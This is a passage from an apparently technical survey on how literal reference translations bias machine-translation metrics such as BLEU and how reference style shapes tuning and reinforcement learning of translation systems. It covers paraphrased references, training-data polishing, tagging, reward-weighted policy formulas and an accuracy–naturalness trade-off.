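| BLEU, better-rated of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

With the standard reference, BLEU ranks the plain system first, although the raters put it last. Only one of the three pairs is in the right order (back-translation above post-editing), so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. With the paraphrased reference, all three pairs are in the right order, so τ is 1.

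Freitag and colleagues built the better-rated standard references by taking, for each sentence, whichever of the two professional translations had the higher accuracy rating. This removed many of the weaker references, but the plain system still came first in that row, so errors in the references can't be the main cause of the wrong order. The style that both sets share is a much better explanation.

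The result also held on other data and with most other metrics. On the 2018 test set, where linguists paraphrased the references for the English originals, τ for BLEU rose from 0.75 to 0.91. On the 2019 set, τ rose from 0.74 to 0.81 for METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, and from 0.78 to 0.84 for YiSi-1, which compares numerical representations of word meaning. τ stayed at 0.71 for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Almost any output needs many edits to match one of these paraphrases, so the edit count may do little to distinguish good output from bad.

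### Adding references instead of replacing them

A developer might keep the existing references and add more. Freitag and colleagues tried this with BLEU, which accepts several references at once. Two standard references together gave a τ of 0.75, and adding two paraphrased references left it at 0.75. The two paraphrases without the standard references gave 0.79, no better than the first paraphrase alone.

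This is because BLEU counts a run of words as a match if it occurs in any of the references, so an extra reference can add matches but can't remove them. In the Harlem headline example, when the literal German reference and the paraphrase are used together, the literal *weil* sentence keeps its smoothed score of 0.760 because its matches with the literal reference still count. The free version rises only from 0.138 to 0.161. The literal sentence falls to 0.511 only when the paraphrase is the sole reference.

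A second standard reference helps even less, since its translator also tended to stay close to the English. Freitag and colleagues found that most matches with paraphrased references were also matches with standard references, so adding paraphrases to a standard set hardly changed the total number of matches.

Machine-written paraphrases have the same problem if a developer only adds them to the existing references. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on translations into English in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*. The extra references generally brought BLEU closer to human judgement, and more diverse paraphrases helped more. But the gains were slight, even with human paraphrases written to be as different as possible.

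The same team entered a version of BLEU with five automatic paraphrases in the WMT metrics contest. Compared with ordinary sentence-level BLEU, the paraphrases raised the correlation with human scores from 0.436 to 0.543 for English–Czech but lowered it from 0.823 to 0.774 for English–German (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*).

Another way to use several references is to score the output against each one separately and average the scores. The literal Harlem sentence would then score about 0.64, the average of 0.760 and 0.511, so it would lose points for not resembling the paraphrase.

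In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) tested averaging each metric's scores over several references. They used English–Czech news with four human translations of each sentence, and six metrics, from BLEU to the learned metric COMET. The average τ was 0.154 with the best single reference and 0.166 with scores averaged over all four. These figures are much lower than those of Freitag and colleagues because they come from comparing translations of single sentences, which is far harder than ranking whole systems. Most of the benefit came from the first seven references.

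Taking the highest of the four scores worked almost as well as averaging them, with a τ of 0.165. That rule doesn't penalise a literal output if one of the references is literal, so the improvement probably came from covering more correct wordings, and the bias towards literal ones probably changed little. The two rules should differ more in training, because a policy can raise the highest score by imitating only the most literal reference, but to raise the average it has to do well against the others too.

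Averaging over a mixture of standard and paraphrased references has also helped. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) describes a learned metric that predicts human ratings of English–German translations. Its predictions improved, and its confidence intervals narrowed, when it averaged over two standard references and one paraphrase.

### The costs of paraphrasing and later tests

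A heavy paraphrase can lose some of the meaning. In the 2019 data, the average accuracy rating fell from 85.3 for the standard reference to 81.8 for its paraphrase, and from 86.7 for the second reference to 80.8 for its paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues suspected that the ratings fell partly because raters find non-literal translations harder to judge.

Experts who marked individual errors in the 2020 English–German translations also found the paraphrase worse. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists their average scores, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The two standard references scored 0.75 and 0.91, the paraphrase of the second scored 1.41, and the best machine translation system scored 2.02. Some of the loss in quality is therefore probably real, but the paraphrase was still better than any system that year. Today's systems have outranked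 many human references, so a paraphrase may no longer beat them. A linguist who rewords a mistranslated reference without checking the source will usually keep the mistake.

One remedy is to commission two paraphrases and keep the one that raters find more accurate. Freitag and colleagues built a set of references this way, and its average rating was 89.1, higher than that of either standard reference. That average overstates the set's quality, because they chose each paraphrase by the same ratings, some of which were high by chance. The selection made no real difference to BLEU's agreement with human raters. It raised YiSi-1's agreement slightly, from τ = 0.84 to 0.86, but more than doubled the cost. They recommended using a single paraphrase.

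Paraphrased references also produce low scores. With the paraphrase, the three systems in the table are only 0.4 BLEU points apart, and a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. The remaining matches are more informative because they tend to be names and facts, but there are fewer of them. Having fewer matches matters less over 1,997 sentences than on a single sentence, where an output may share no four-word run with the paraphrase and its score will depend heavily on smoothing. A reward has to score single outputs, and the correlations reported by Freitag and colleagues do not show how well a paraphrase works for that.

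The organisers of the 2020 WMT metrics contest supplied an ordinary English–German reference, a second by another translator and a paraphrase. They compared the metrics' scores for 11 systems with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise in exact proportion.

| Reference for BLEU | Correlation, 11 systems |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.825 |
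| Second standard | 0.844 |
| Paraphrase | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.822 |

The advantage of paraphrasing had almost disappeared. Other metrics gave mixed results. Switching from the standard reference to the paraphrase raised the correlation for chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, from 0.862 to 0.883, but lowered it for CharacTER, which counts character edits, from 0.868 to 0.835. With so few systems, none of these differences means much.

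The paraphrase made a large difference when the organisers added the second professional translation to the list of outputs. Human raters gave this translation the highest score, but BLEU with the standard reference did not reflect its quality. The correlation for the enlarged list was only 0.458 with the standard reference, compared with 0.868 with the paraphrase. The paraphrase brought no such gain when the organisers added the other professional translation instead. The correlation was then 0.672 with a standard reference and 0.665 with the paraphrase. The linguists had made the paraphrase from that translation, so leftover shared wording may have pushed the translation's score too high.

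These results suggest that a paraphrased reference helps most when the outputs differ in style. The leading contest systems used similar methods, so they probably worded their translations similarly, and a bias towards literal text would affect them all about equally. The three systems in the 2019 comparison and the human translation of 2020 did differ in style. A policy in training may also produce both literal and free translations of one sentence, and the reward determines which is reinforced.

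The human ratings behind all these correlations are uncertain. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the ranking of the 2020 metrics changed completely when expert error marking replaced the official ratings. A small change in correlation may therefore reflect the raters as much as the references.

The paraphrase results for 2018, 2019 and 2020 all concern English to German. Zouhar and Bojar's Czech data come closest to a test in another language, and they don't support freer references. Two of their four translations came from ordinary agencies and one from a high-quality agency. Translation scholars produced the fourth, which was the most expensive, and often restructured sentences to avoid translationese and use natural Czech word order. The high-quality agency's version worked best as a reference, with an average τ of 0.154, and the scholars' version came second with 0.147.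 These values correspond to ordering 57.7% and 57.4% of pairs correctly, so the freer reference did no real harm but brought no benefit for the extra money.

Zouhar and Bojar attribute this to the systems of 2020, whose output was rather literal and therefore hard to match with a restructured reference. They expected such references to work better with more fluent language models. Today's models are more fluent, so the comparison is worth repeating with them.

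The cheapest of the four references, which was largely corrected output from one of the competing systems, did worst, with a τ of 0.129. When professional translators revised it, τ rose by 0.025, but revision added only 0.004 to the high-quality agency's version and 0.002 to the scholars'. A developer with a limited budget should therefore correct poor references before paying to make good ones less literal.

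### Polishing or filtering training references

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the reference text, so it learns the reference's style directly. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark overly literal passages in 500 examples from the training set of ALMA, a language model specialised for translation. The marked passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 34.2% of the German–English examples and 40.4% of the English–Chinese ones. The training set came from older test and validation sets, including those of WMT, so the literal references that distort evaluation had also become training targets.

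Li and colleagues first looked for a way to get more natural translations from an existing model. By the same measure, 43% of GPT-4's English–Chinese translations were markedly literal. The share fell to 35% when the prompt asked for natural style, and to 25% when GPT-4 translated first and then polished its own translation. For German–English, asking for natural style didn't help (the share went from 50% to 53%), but polishing lowered it to 42%. The model could evidently write more naturally than it did when only asked to translate.

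They therefore had GPT-4 polish the references in a training set of about 31,600 pairs, and fine-tuned smaller models on the result. To check whether any improvement came simply from copying a stronger model, they also fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's direct translations of the sources. The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The ranks are averages from the three translators, who ordered the outputs by naturalness from 1 (best) to 3.

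| Training targets | Perplexity, English–Chinese | Perplexity, German–English | Rank, English–Chinese | Rank, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Direct GPT-4 translations | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing the references clearly improved naturalness, much more than direct translation by GPT-4 did. In one example, the model trained on the original references wrote that amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", translating the German verb *aufwarten* word for word. The model trained on polished references wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

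Accuracy doesn't seem to have fallen. Li and colleagues measured it with a learned metric that compares the output with the source and uses no reference, so literal references could not bias the comparison directly. The score rose from 80.0 to 81.8 for English–Chinese and from 80.5 to 81.0 for German–English. The control models improved by similar amounts, so the gain probably came from GPT-4's general ability rather than the polishing.

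The human ranks are better evidence than the perplexities. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the translators' markings of literal text (0.34 for English–Chinese and 0.21 for German–English), and bland, common phrasing also scores well on it. Polishing also carries a risk. If GPT-4 rewrites every reference, a reference-based reward can favour outputs that sound like GPT-4, just as it previously favoured outputs that sounded like a translator. Developers should therefore check the polished references for GPT-4's own habits as well as for changes in meaning.

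Filtering takes less work and adds no new style. Li and colleagues ranked the training pairs by reference perplexity and removed the least natural ones. Removing 20% improved both the naturalness and the estimated quality of the outputs. Naturalness kept improving up to 40%, but removing much more than that made both worse. The filter can also discard good references on unusual subjects, so it makes sense to check what it removes before training on the rest.

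### Tagging natural and translated text

Tagging leaves the references unchanged and labels each one for the model as original text or a translation. In Riley and colleagues' English–French experiment, a developer could request natural French by adding the tag for original text to a new English sentence. Ideally, the training data never pairs this tag with original English, because the English paired with original French is a translation.

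It worked for French, even compared with an ordinary, untagged model. French speakers found the tagged model's natural style more fluent in 31.9% of comparisons and the untagged model more fluent in 26.6%. Average accuracy rose significantly, from 4.51 to 4.72 on a six-point scale, although BLEU fell from 43.9 to 41.5. The untagged model translated "tax free" literally as *libre d'impôt*, while the natural style used *pas imposable*, which is more likely to appear in French documents.

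Most of the gain in accuracy does not depend on requesting natural text. The same model's output in the translated style scored 4.67, also significantly better than the untagged model's output. Riley and colleagues suggest that sorting the data let the model learn both styles more precisely.

English–German was less successful. With the natural style, BLEU on English originals fell from 36.3 to 28.3, a much larger drop than for French. Even when each half of the test data got its matching style, the overall score was slightly below that of the untagged model. The German data may have been too small to learn two styles from, with only about 5 million pairs against 41 million for French. Riley and colleagues collected human ratings only for French, so it is unclear how much of the German drop came from a change of style rather than worse translation.

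Bad tags can do harm. Riley and colleagues also tried tagging pairs by the ratio of the two sentences' lengths. Asking this model for natural French reduced BLEU on target-original data from 44.5 with the untagged model to 36.2. The length rule was evidently sorting pairs by something other than translationese.

With back-translated data, a developer may not need a classifier, because the target side was originally written in the target language. Adding classifier labels gained at most 0.2 BLEU over tagging all back-translated pairs as natural.

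A tag controls what the model produces but doesn't change how a metric scores the output. If the developer later trains the model with a reward based on standard references, the reward will favour the translated style again, because that style earned higher BLEU on English originals.

### Avoiding translated responses altogether

The most radical option is to train on no translated text. It has attracted interest for languages with few native instruction datasets, where developers usually fine-tune on machine-translated English prompts and responses. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative for Norwegian in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*.

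Samuel and colleagues started with a language model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English examples to teach it to answer prompts, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each machine-translated Norwegian prompt, and another language model graded them for overall quality. The first model learned from these graded responses and never from a translated one. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on machine translations of the English responses to the same prompts.

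Five native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 new prompts. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's fluency in 67.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. They judged about a third of the pairs equally fluent. Where they saw a difference, it mostly came from occasional traces of translationese in the other model's answers.

Even a little translated text may reduce fluency. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before the first fine-tuning step, the final model's automatic fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. The scorer agreed with the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but far from certain. They also cite a 2026 study by Kunz in which fine-tuning on machine-translated Swedish quickly reduced fluency.

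The Norwegian reward did use a reference, the English model answer from the original dataset, which let the grading model check a response's content. But because the reference was in English, a Norwegian response could not score well by repeating its words. Using a reference in a different language from the output removes the simplest way to earn reward through imitation. A response might still gain by following the structure of the English answer, though in a longer run with a stronger grader, fluency stayed at about 93% after the first 50 steps.

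This method depends on a starting model that already writes the language well, and smaller languages may not have one. It is also less certain to work for translation. The Norwegian policy answered Norwegian prompts and was never given the English answers, whereas a translation policy is always given the source sentence. Kunz and colleagues found that including the English sentence made smaller models more likely to prefer literal Swedish. A policy that learns only from its own translations doesn't pick up the literalness of human references, but training can still reinforce literal phrasing that the policy already produces.

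## What a system learns when it is tuned to one kind of reference

Paraphrased references can change which existing system scores best, and they can also change the system itself if a developer builds it to score well on them. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag and colleagues tested this by tuning one English–German pipeline twice, once to standard references and once to paraphrases. To tune it, they used scores on a separate set of sentences to decide which components to include and how much weight to give them.

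### The two-way tuning experiment

The pipeline was a rebuilt version of the Facebook system that won the 2019 WMT contest. Freitag and colleagues built it twice, adding components one at a time and using the 2018 test set for every decision. In one run, they scored all 2,998 sentence pairs in that set against the standard references. In the other, they used only the 1,500 sentences originally written in English and scored them against paraphrases. They then compared the two finished systems on the 2019 test set, which they had not used for any decision.

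| 2019 test set | Tuned to standard references | Tuned to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality rating | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The human results come from 20 linguists and 1,000 sentences. Half of the linguists saw the English source with both translations and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). The other half saw only the two translations and said which was more fluent or, in the remaining 9% of cases, that they were equal.

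A developer relying on standard BLEU would have discarded the better system, which scored even lower than the pipeline's first baseline. That baseline was trained on uncleaned data, without any of the later steps, and scored 40.9.

### The choices that diverged

Cleaning the training data, adding back-translations and fine-tuning on older WMT test sets and news commentary all raised both scores on the 2018 data. Both pipelines therefore include these three steps, and the finished systems differ only in the steps that follow.

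One difference was ensembling, in which several models predict each word together. An ensemble of four models raised the standard score on the 2018 data from 47.7 to 49.8 but lowered the paraphrase score from 13.8 to 13.7. The standard pipeline kept the ensemble, and the other pipeline dropped it. Freitag and colleagues suspect that an ensemble promotes common, average language, because it favours wording that all the models agree on. Such wording is common in standard references but rare in heavy paraphrases. A decrease of 0.1 is weak evidence for dropping the ensemble, although the decrease on the 2019 data was larger, at 0.3.

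The other difference was reranking. The system generated 50 translations of each sentence and chose one using a weighted sum of 23 scores. Eleven of the scores came from models that estimated how probable the German was given the English, and ten from models that estimated the reverse. The last two came from German language models, one trained on original German news and the other on English news machine-translated into German. An automatic search found the weights that gave the highest BLEU on the tuning set, so it could move the system towards natural or translated German by changing the weights.

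The next table shows results for both pipelines on the 2019 data, starting from the last step they shared. The middle column uses the reversed German–English test set, where the reference is original German.

| | Standard reference | Original German as reference | Paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (shared) | 41.1 | 41.3 | 13.6 |
| With ensemble | 43.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 |
| With ensemble, reranked for standard references | 45.0 | 41.2 | 13.4 |
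| No ensemble, reranked for paraphrases | 39.8 | 44.0 | 13.7 |

Reranking moved the two systems' scores in opposite directions. With weights tuned to standard references, the score rose 1.4 points on those references and fell 0.9 on original German. With weights tuned to paraphrases, it fell 1.3 points on the standard references and rose 2.7 on original German. The paraphrase tuning used no original German references, so that gain is good evidence that the system had moved towards the way Germans write, and not just towards the odd wording a linguist might produce when told to change everything.

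The ensemble is harder to judge because it raised the score on original German as well as on the standard references, so its gains can't all come from imitating translators. The linguists compared only the finished systems, so it is unclear whether dropping the ensemble improved the translations or whether all of the improvement came from reranking. The paraphrase score is also an imperfect measure of naturalness, since it rose by 0.5 after fine-tuning, while the score on original German fell from 43.1 to 41.3.

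Two of the published examples show what the difference looks like in practice.

| English source | Tuned to standard references | Tuned to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's a different beast. | Morgen ist ein anderes Biest. | Morgen ist alles anders. |
| Thirty-two percent supported such a run. | 32 Prozent unterstützten einen solchen Lauf. | 32 Prozent sprachen sich für einen solchen Ansturm aus. |

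The saying about the beast does not exist in German, so the literal version is baffling, while *Morgen ist alles anders* ("Tomorrow everything is different") gives the meaning. In the other sentence the freer system went wrong, because *Ansturm* means a rush or an onslaught. Freitag and colleagues count the plainer *Lauf* as correct. (If the sentence is about running for office, as it seems to be, the usual German word would be *Kandidatur*.)

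### Whether the system learned a style

The system tuned to standard references might have learned the habits of particular translators instead of a general style. Freitag and colleagues checked this by scoring the same outputs against a second professional translation of the 2019 test set and a paraphrase of that translation. The system tuned to standard references again scored higher on the professional translation, by 36.7 to 34.4, and again scored lower on the paraphrase, by 13.1 to 13.5. They concluded that tuning had fitted each system to a style of reference rather than to one set of texts.

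This is right about the direction, but the lead on standard references shrank from 5.2 points to 2.3, so more than half of it depended on who translated the test set. The references used for tuning and the first set of test references both came from WMT, and they may share patterns of wording that the second translator didn't use.

A more serious problem is that the two tuning sets differed in translation direction as well as in style. All the sentences in the paraphrased set were originally written in English, like those in the 2019 test. In the standard set, half were English translations of German news.

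The direction in which a tuning set was translated can by itself change which system's output people prefer. In *The Effect of Translationese on Tuning for Statistical Machine Translation*, Stymne (2017) kept the models of older, statistical systems fixed and changed only the original language of the tuning set. For German to English, one annotator compared 100 short outputs from each system and preferred the system tuned in the matching direction in 26 cases and the other in 9. The rest were identical or equally good.

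Much of this seems to come from length. In the data that Stymne used, German text had 1.03 words per English word when it was a translation but only 0.88 when it was the original. An English–German system tuned to original German references learned to produce short translations, with 11% fewer words than the references when it translated English originals. The system tuned to translated references matched the length of the references exactly and had a higher BLEU score, 21.0 compared with 19.5.

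Part of the higher quality rating in the two-way experiment could therefore come from tuning in the right translation direction. The greater naturalness is harder to explain this way, because half of the standard tuning set had original German as its reference, which should have made the system tuned on it more natural. Tuning to standard references for English originals alone would probably have produced an even more literal system and led the developers to drop back-translation. A third run, tuned to the standard references for the same 1,500 sentences that the linguists paraphrased, would settle this.

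Only one linguist judged each item, so we can't tell from the ratings how often linguists would have disagreed. Across 1,000 items, individual errors should mostly cancel out, and both differences were far too large to be due to chance. A preference shared by all the fluency raters would remain, but a separate group of linguists rated quality and preferred the same system.

The experiment covers one language pair. The closest test in other languages comes from Li and colleagues, who changed the references used for fine-tuning instead of those used for tuning. In addition to their main experiments, they trained a model to translate from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. When GPT-4 had polished the references, the perplexity of the outputs fell in all four languages, by 7.6 on average, and a reference-free quality score rose in all four. These are automatic measures, but they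 suggest that the effect isn't limited to one pair.

This experiment used system selection and reranking, not reinforcement learning. The two systems drew on the same trained networks, and the tuning changed only 23 weights and the decision about the ensemble. Even so, the standard score changed by five points, which suggests that reference style strongly influences the result of tuning. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself and can shift its output much more. It also needs scores for single sentences, which are noisier with paraphrased references.

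### How a reward changes the policy

Reranking picks one translation from a list, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probability of every translation the model could write. The size of the change has an exact formula when the developer uses a KL penalty. For a given source sentence, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to output y, and r(y) the reward. For a policy π, the objective of expected reward minus β × KL is then

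Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that maximises it. Differentiate with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

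π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

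For any two outputs, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

In an invented example, two translations are equally good, but the literal one gets a reward of 0.45 because it shares more wording with the reference, while the natural one gets 0.40. The starting model is equally likely to write either. With β = 0.02, tuning multiplies the odds of the literal translation by exp(0.05/0.02) = e^2.5, or about 12, and raises its share from 50% to 92%.

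| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of the literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 99% |

A gap of 0.05 is modest. In the Harlem headline example, the literal *weil* sentence and the paraphrase were about 0.25 apart in smoothed BLEU, which gives a factor of 12 even at β = 0.10.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it produces the natural translation 90% of the time, the same factor of 12 raises the literal translation's share from 10% to about 58%. No reward can make the tuned model produce an output that the starting model never produces, because the factor multiplies a probability of zero.

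Suppose the natural translation is better and gains 0.03 in reward for that, but loses 0.05 for its wording. The literal translation then scores 0.02 higher overall, so the policy still moves towards it. Raising β limits this move, but it weakens the policy's preference for good translations over bad ones elsewhere just as much.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but real runs stop earlier, and many modify the rewards. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each source sentence (eight in their case), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four translations score 0.45 and four score 0.40, their rewards become +1 and −1. Four excellent translations at 0.9 and four terrible ones at 0.1 would get the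 same values. When all eight translations are accurate, small differences in wording can therefore change the policy as much as large differences in quality would.

Feng and colleagues also set β to zero for their main runs. As β approaches zero in the formula, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output, so only the limited length of training keeps the policy from always producing that output.

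### Training on BLEU by reinforcement learning

Developers had tuned the weights of statistical translation systems to BLEU since the early 2000s. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to neural networks with an algorithm called MIXER. The network generates a whole sentence and then receives one reward based on how the sentence compares with the reference. The paper describes the references as a training set of "optimal sequences of actions", which for a translation assumes that no other wording could be better.

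A year later, Wu, Schuster and colleagues tried the approach on a large scale at Google. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), they first trained their networks on reference translations in the usual way and then continued with reinforcement learning. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four words, calculates the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, and takes the lower of the two. GLEU avoids the problem of zero scores but still favours shared wording. The literal Harlem sentence scores 0.76 and the paraphrase 0.50.

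They kept a small amount of ordinary training on the references for stability. Unlike a KL penalty, this term pulled the policy further towards the references.

The reward raised average BLEU for English to French from 38.95 to 39.92, but not for English to German (24.67 before and 24.60 after). For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues combined eight English–French models. Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6.

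| English–French | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The raters saw no improvement. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people value. The first two are plausible. The move from the older system to the neural one raised ratings by about 0.18 points per BLEU point, and at that rate a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise them by only 0.14 points. Still, because of this result, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

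Another explanation is that the method barely learned from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system on expected BLEU, and its test score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. Its predictions also became more peaked, with more of the probability going to words that were already likely.

Training can make a model's top words more probable even when the reward isn't useful. In a simulation where every word earned the same reward, a single update was far more likely to raise the probability of the top words than to lower it, because the model samples those words most often. In a simulation with a useful reward, the best word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real system, when the reference word was not the model's first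 choice, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed part of this. They varied how peaked the predictions were during training and found that the BLEU gains didn't depend on it. One way of scaling the reward improved BLEU without making the predictions any more peaked than the standard method did. So the systems did learn something from the reward, but the gains were small, and we shouldn't expect systems that changed so little to have picked up much of the references' style.

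Raters in a later study did see a slight improvement. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained systems to translate four languages into English, with smoothed BLEU as the reward, and BLEU rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. For three of the languages, crowd-workers compared the outputs with those of the original systems. They judged the BLEU-trained system better at conveying the meaning in 26% of comparisons and worse in 16%, and more fluent in 21% and less fluent in 17%. This is weak evidence, since there were at most 150 comparisons. It is also hard to interpret, because few available workers knew the source languages, so Shu and colleagues asked them to judge by the reference translation. They may therefore have favoured resemblance to the reference, which BLEU also rewards.

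Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, also had translators rate outputs by how much of the reference's information they conveyed. Systems rewarded for similarity in meaning did better than those rewarded for BLEU or trained in the ordinary way for every language except Turkish, where the new reward led to a lot of repetition.

Large language models respond much more strongly to a BLEU reward. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three rewards: BLEU, a learned metric called COMETKiwi that compares the output with the source rather than a reference, and the sum of the two. The table includes XCOMET, a learned metric that was not part of any of the rewards but is related to COMETKiwi.

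| Reward | BLEU, English–Chinese | XCOMET, English–Chinese | BLEU, Chinese–English | XCOMET, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 86.1 |
| Both | 41.0 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 86.2 |

Training on BLEU raised the English-to-Chinese BLEU score by nine points, about ten times the gain in Google's system, but the XCOMET score barely changed. For Chinese to English, XCOMET fell below the starting model's score. In Feng and colleagues' examples, the BLEU reward led to literal translations. Because these quality measures are automatic, they are weaker evidence than the linguists' ratings in the two-way tuning experiment, but they support the same conclusion.

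Adding BLEU to another reward has had mixed results. *TAT-R1* (2025) reports that adding it to a COMET reward, which also uses a reference, raised the English–Chinese BLEU score from 36.1 to 41.0 but lowered the COMET score and made the example translations visibly worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the best reward for Tibetan–Chinese translation left BLEU out, and says BLEU brings back some of the rigidity of imitation. However, that study judged the outputs by similarity in meaning, which is very close to what the best reward measured.

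*Better Literary Translation* (2026) combines a learned reward model with BLEU at different weights and scores the results on a 100-point scale. The reward model alone reached 64.5. Adding BLEU with a weight of 0.05 raised the score to 67.3, but doubling that weight lowered it to 66.8. BLEU alone reached 65.5, so a reward that ignores the reference's wording isn't necessarily better than one that rewards matching it.

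## Why one score cannot secure both accuracy and naturalness

Adding BLEU to another reward sometimes improves translations and sometimes makes them worse. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that no single score, even one better than BLEU, can secure both accuracy and naturalness. Whichever accuracy metric a developer picks, they argue, the system that maximises it will almost never produce perfectly natural translations. They adapted the argument from Blau and Michaeli's 2018 result about restoring damaged images.

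### The accuracy–naturalness curve

Flamich and colleagues treat a translation system Q as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible translation of a source text. Its accuracy is

accuracy(Q) = −E[Δ(x, r, y)]

where x is a source text, r its reference, y a translation sampled from Q, and E the average over all of these. Δ is a penalty that is lowest when y matches the reference. BLEU compares y with r, COMETKiwi compares it with x, and COMET uses both. All three count as accuracy metrics here because they compare the output with something, although COMET learns from human ratings that partly reflect fluency.

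Naturalness ignores the source. Suppose someone feeds the system randomly chosen source texts and keeps only the translations. These follow some overall distribution, Q_out. Let R be the distribution of text first written in the target language. Then

naturalness(Q) = −D(Q_out, R)

where D is a statistical distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The highest possible naturalness is therefore zero, and at that point no critic could tell the translations from original text. A system that ignored its input and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural and completely useless.

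A(N) is the highest accuracy any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N) never rises as N rises, because a stricter requirement can only rule systems out. That would be true of any two properties, so it doesn't by itself show that accuracy and naturalness conflict.

They also prove that A(N) is concave if D is convex, as the usual distances are. Given the most accurate system at each of two levels of naturalness, we can build a third that flips a coin to decide which of the two translates each text. The mixture's accuracy is exactly halfway between theirs. Because D is convex, the mixture's distance from R is at most the average of their distances, so its naturalness is at least halfway between theirs. The most accurate system at the halfway level must be at least as accurate as the mixture, so the curve lies on or above the straight line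 between the two points. The curve therefore gets steeper towards the natural end and flatter towards the accurate end. On the flat part, a small gain in accuracy can mean a large loss of naturalness, and a policy trained hard on one accuracy metric ends up there.

### Why the most accurate system is not perfectly natural

The curve must fall somewhere if the most accurate system is not perfectly natural. That system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution equals R. Its outputs depend on the source language and on which texts people translate from it. Flamich and colleagues argue that R should depend on neither, since otherwise the standard for natural English would depend on whether a text came from German or Japanese. An exact match would then be a coincidence, which they call exceedingly unlikely but do not prove impossible.

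Their example is "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", where "Lehrerin" means a female teacher. The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", leaves out her gender. "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

Suppose a system translates many such sentences, half about women and half about men, and English writers mention the teacher's gender in 2% of such sentences. A translation scores 1 if it gives the gender and 0.9 if it doesn't. The distance is the difference between the 2% and the percentage of the system's translations that give the gender.

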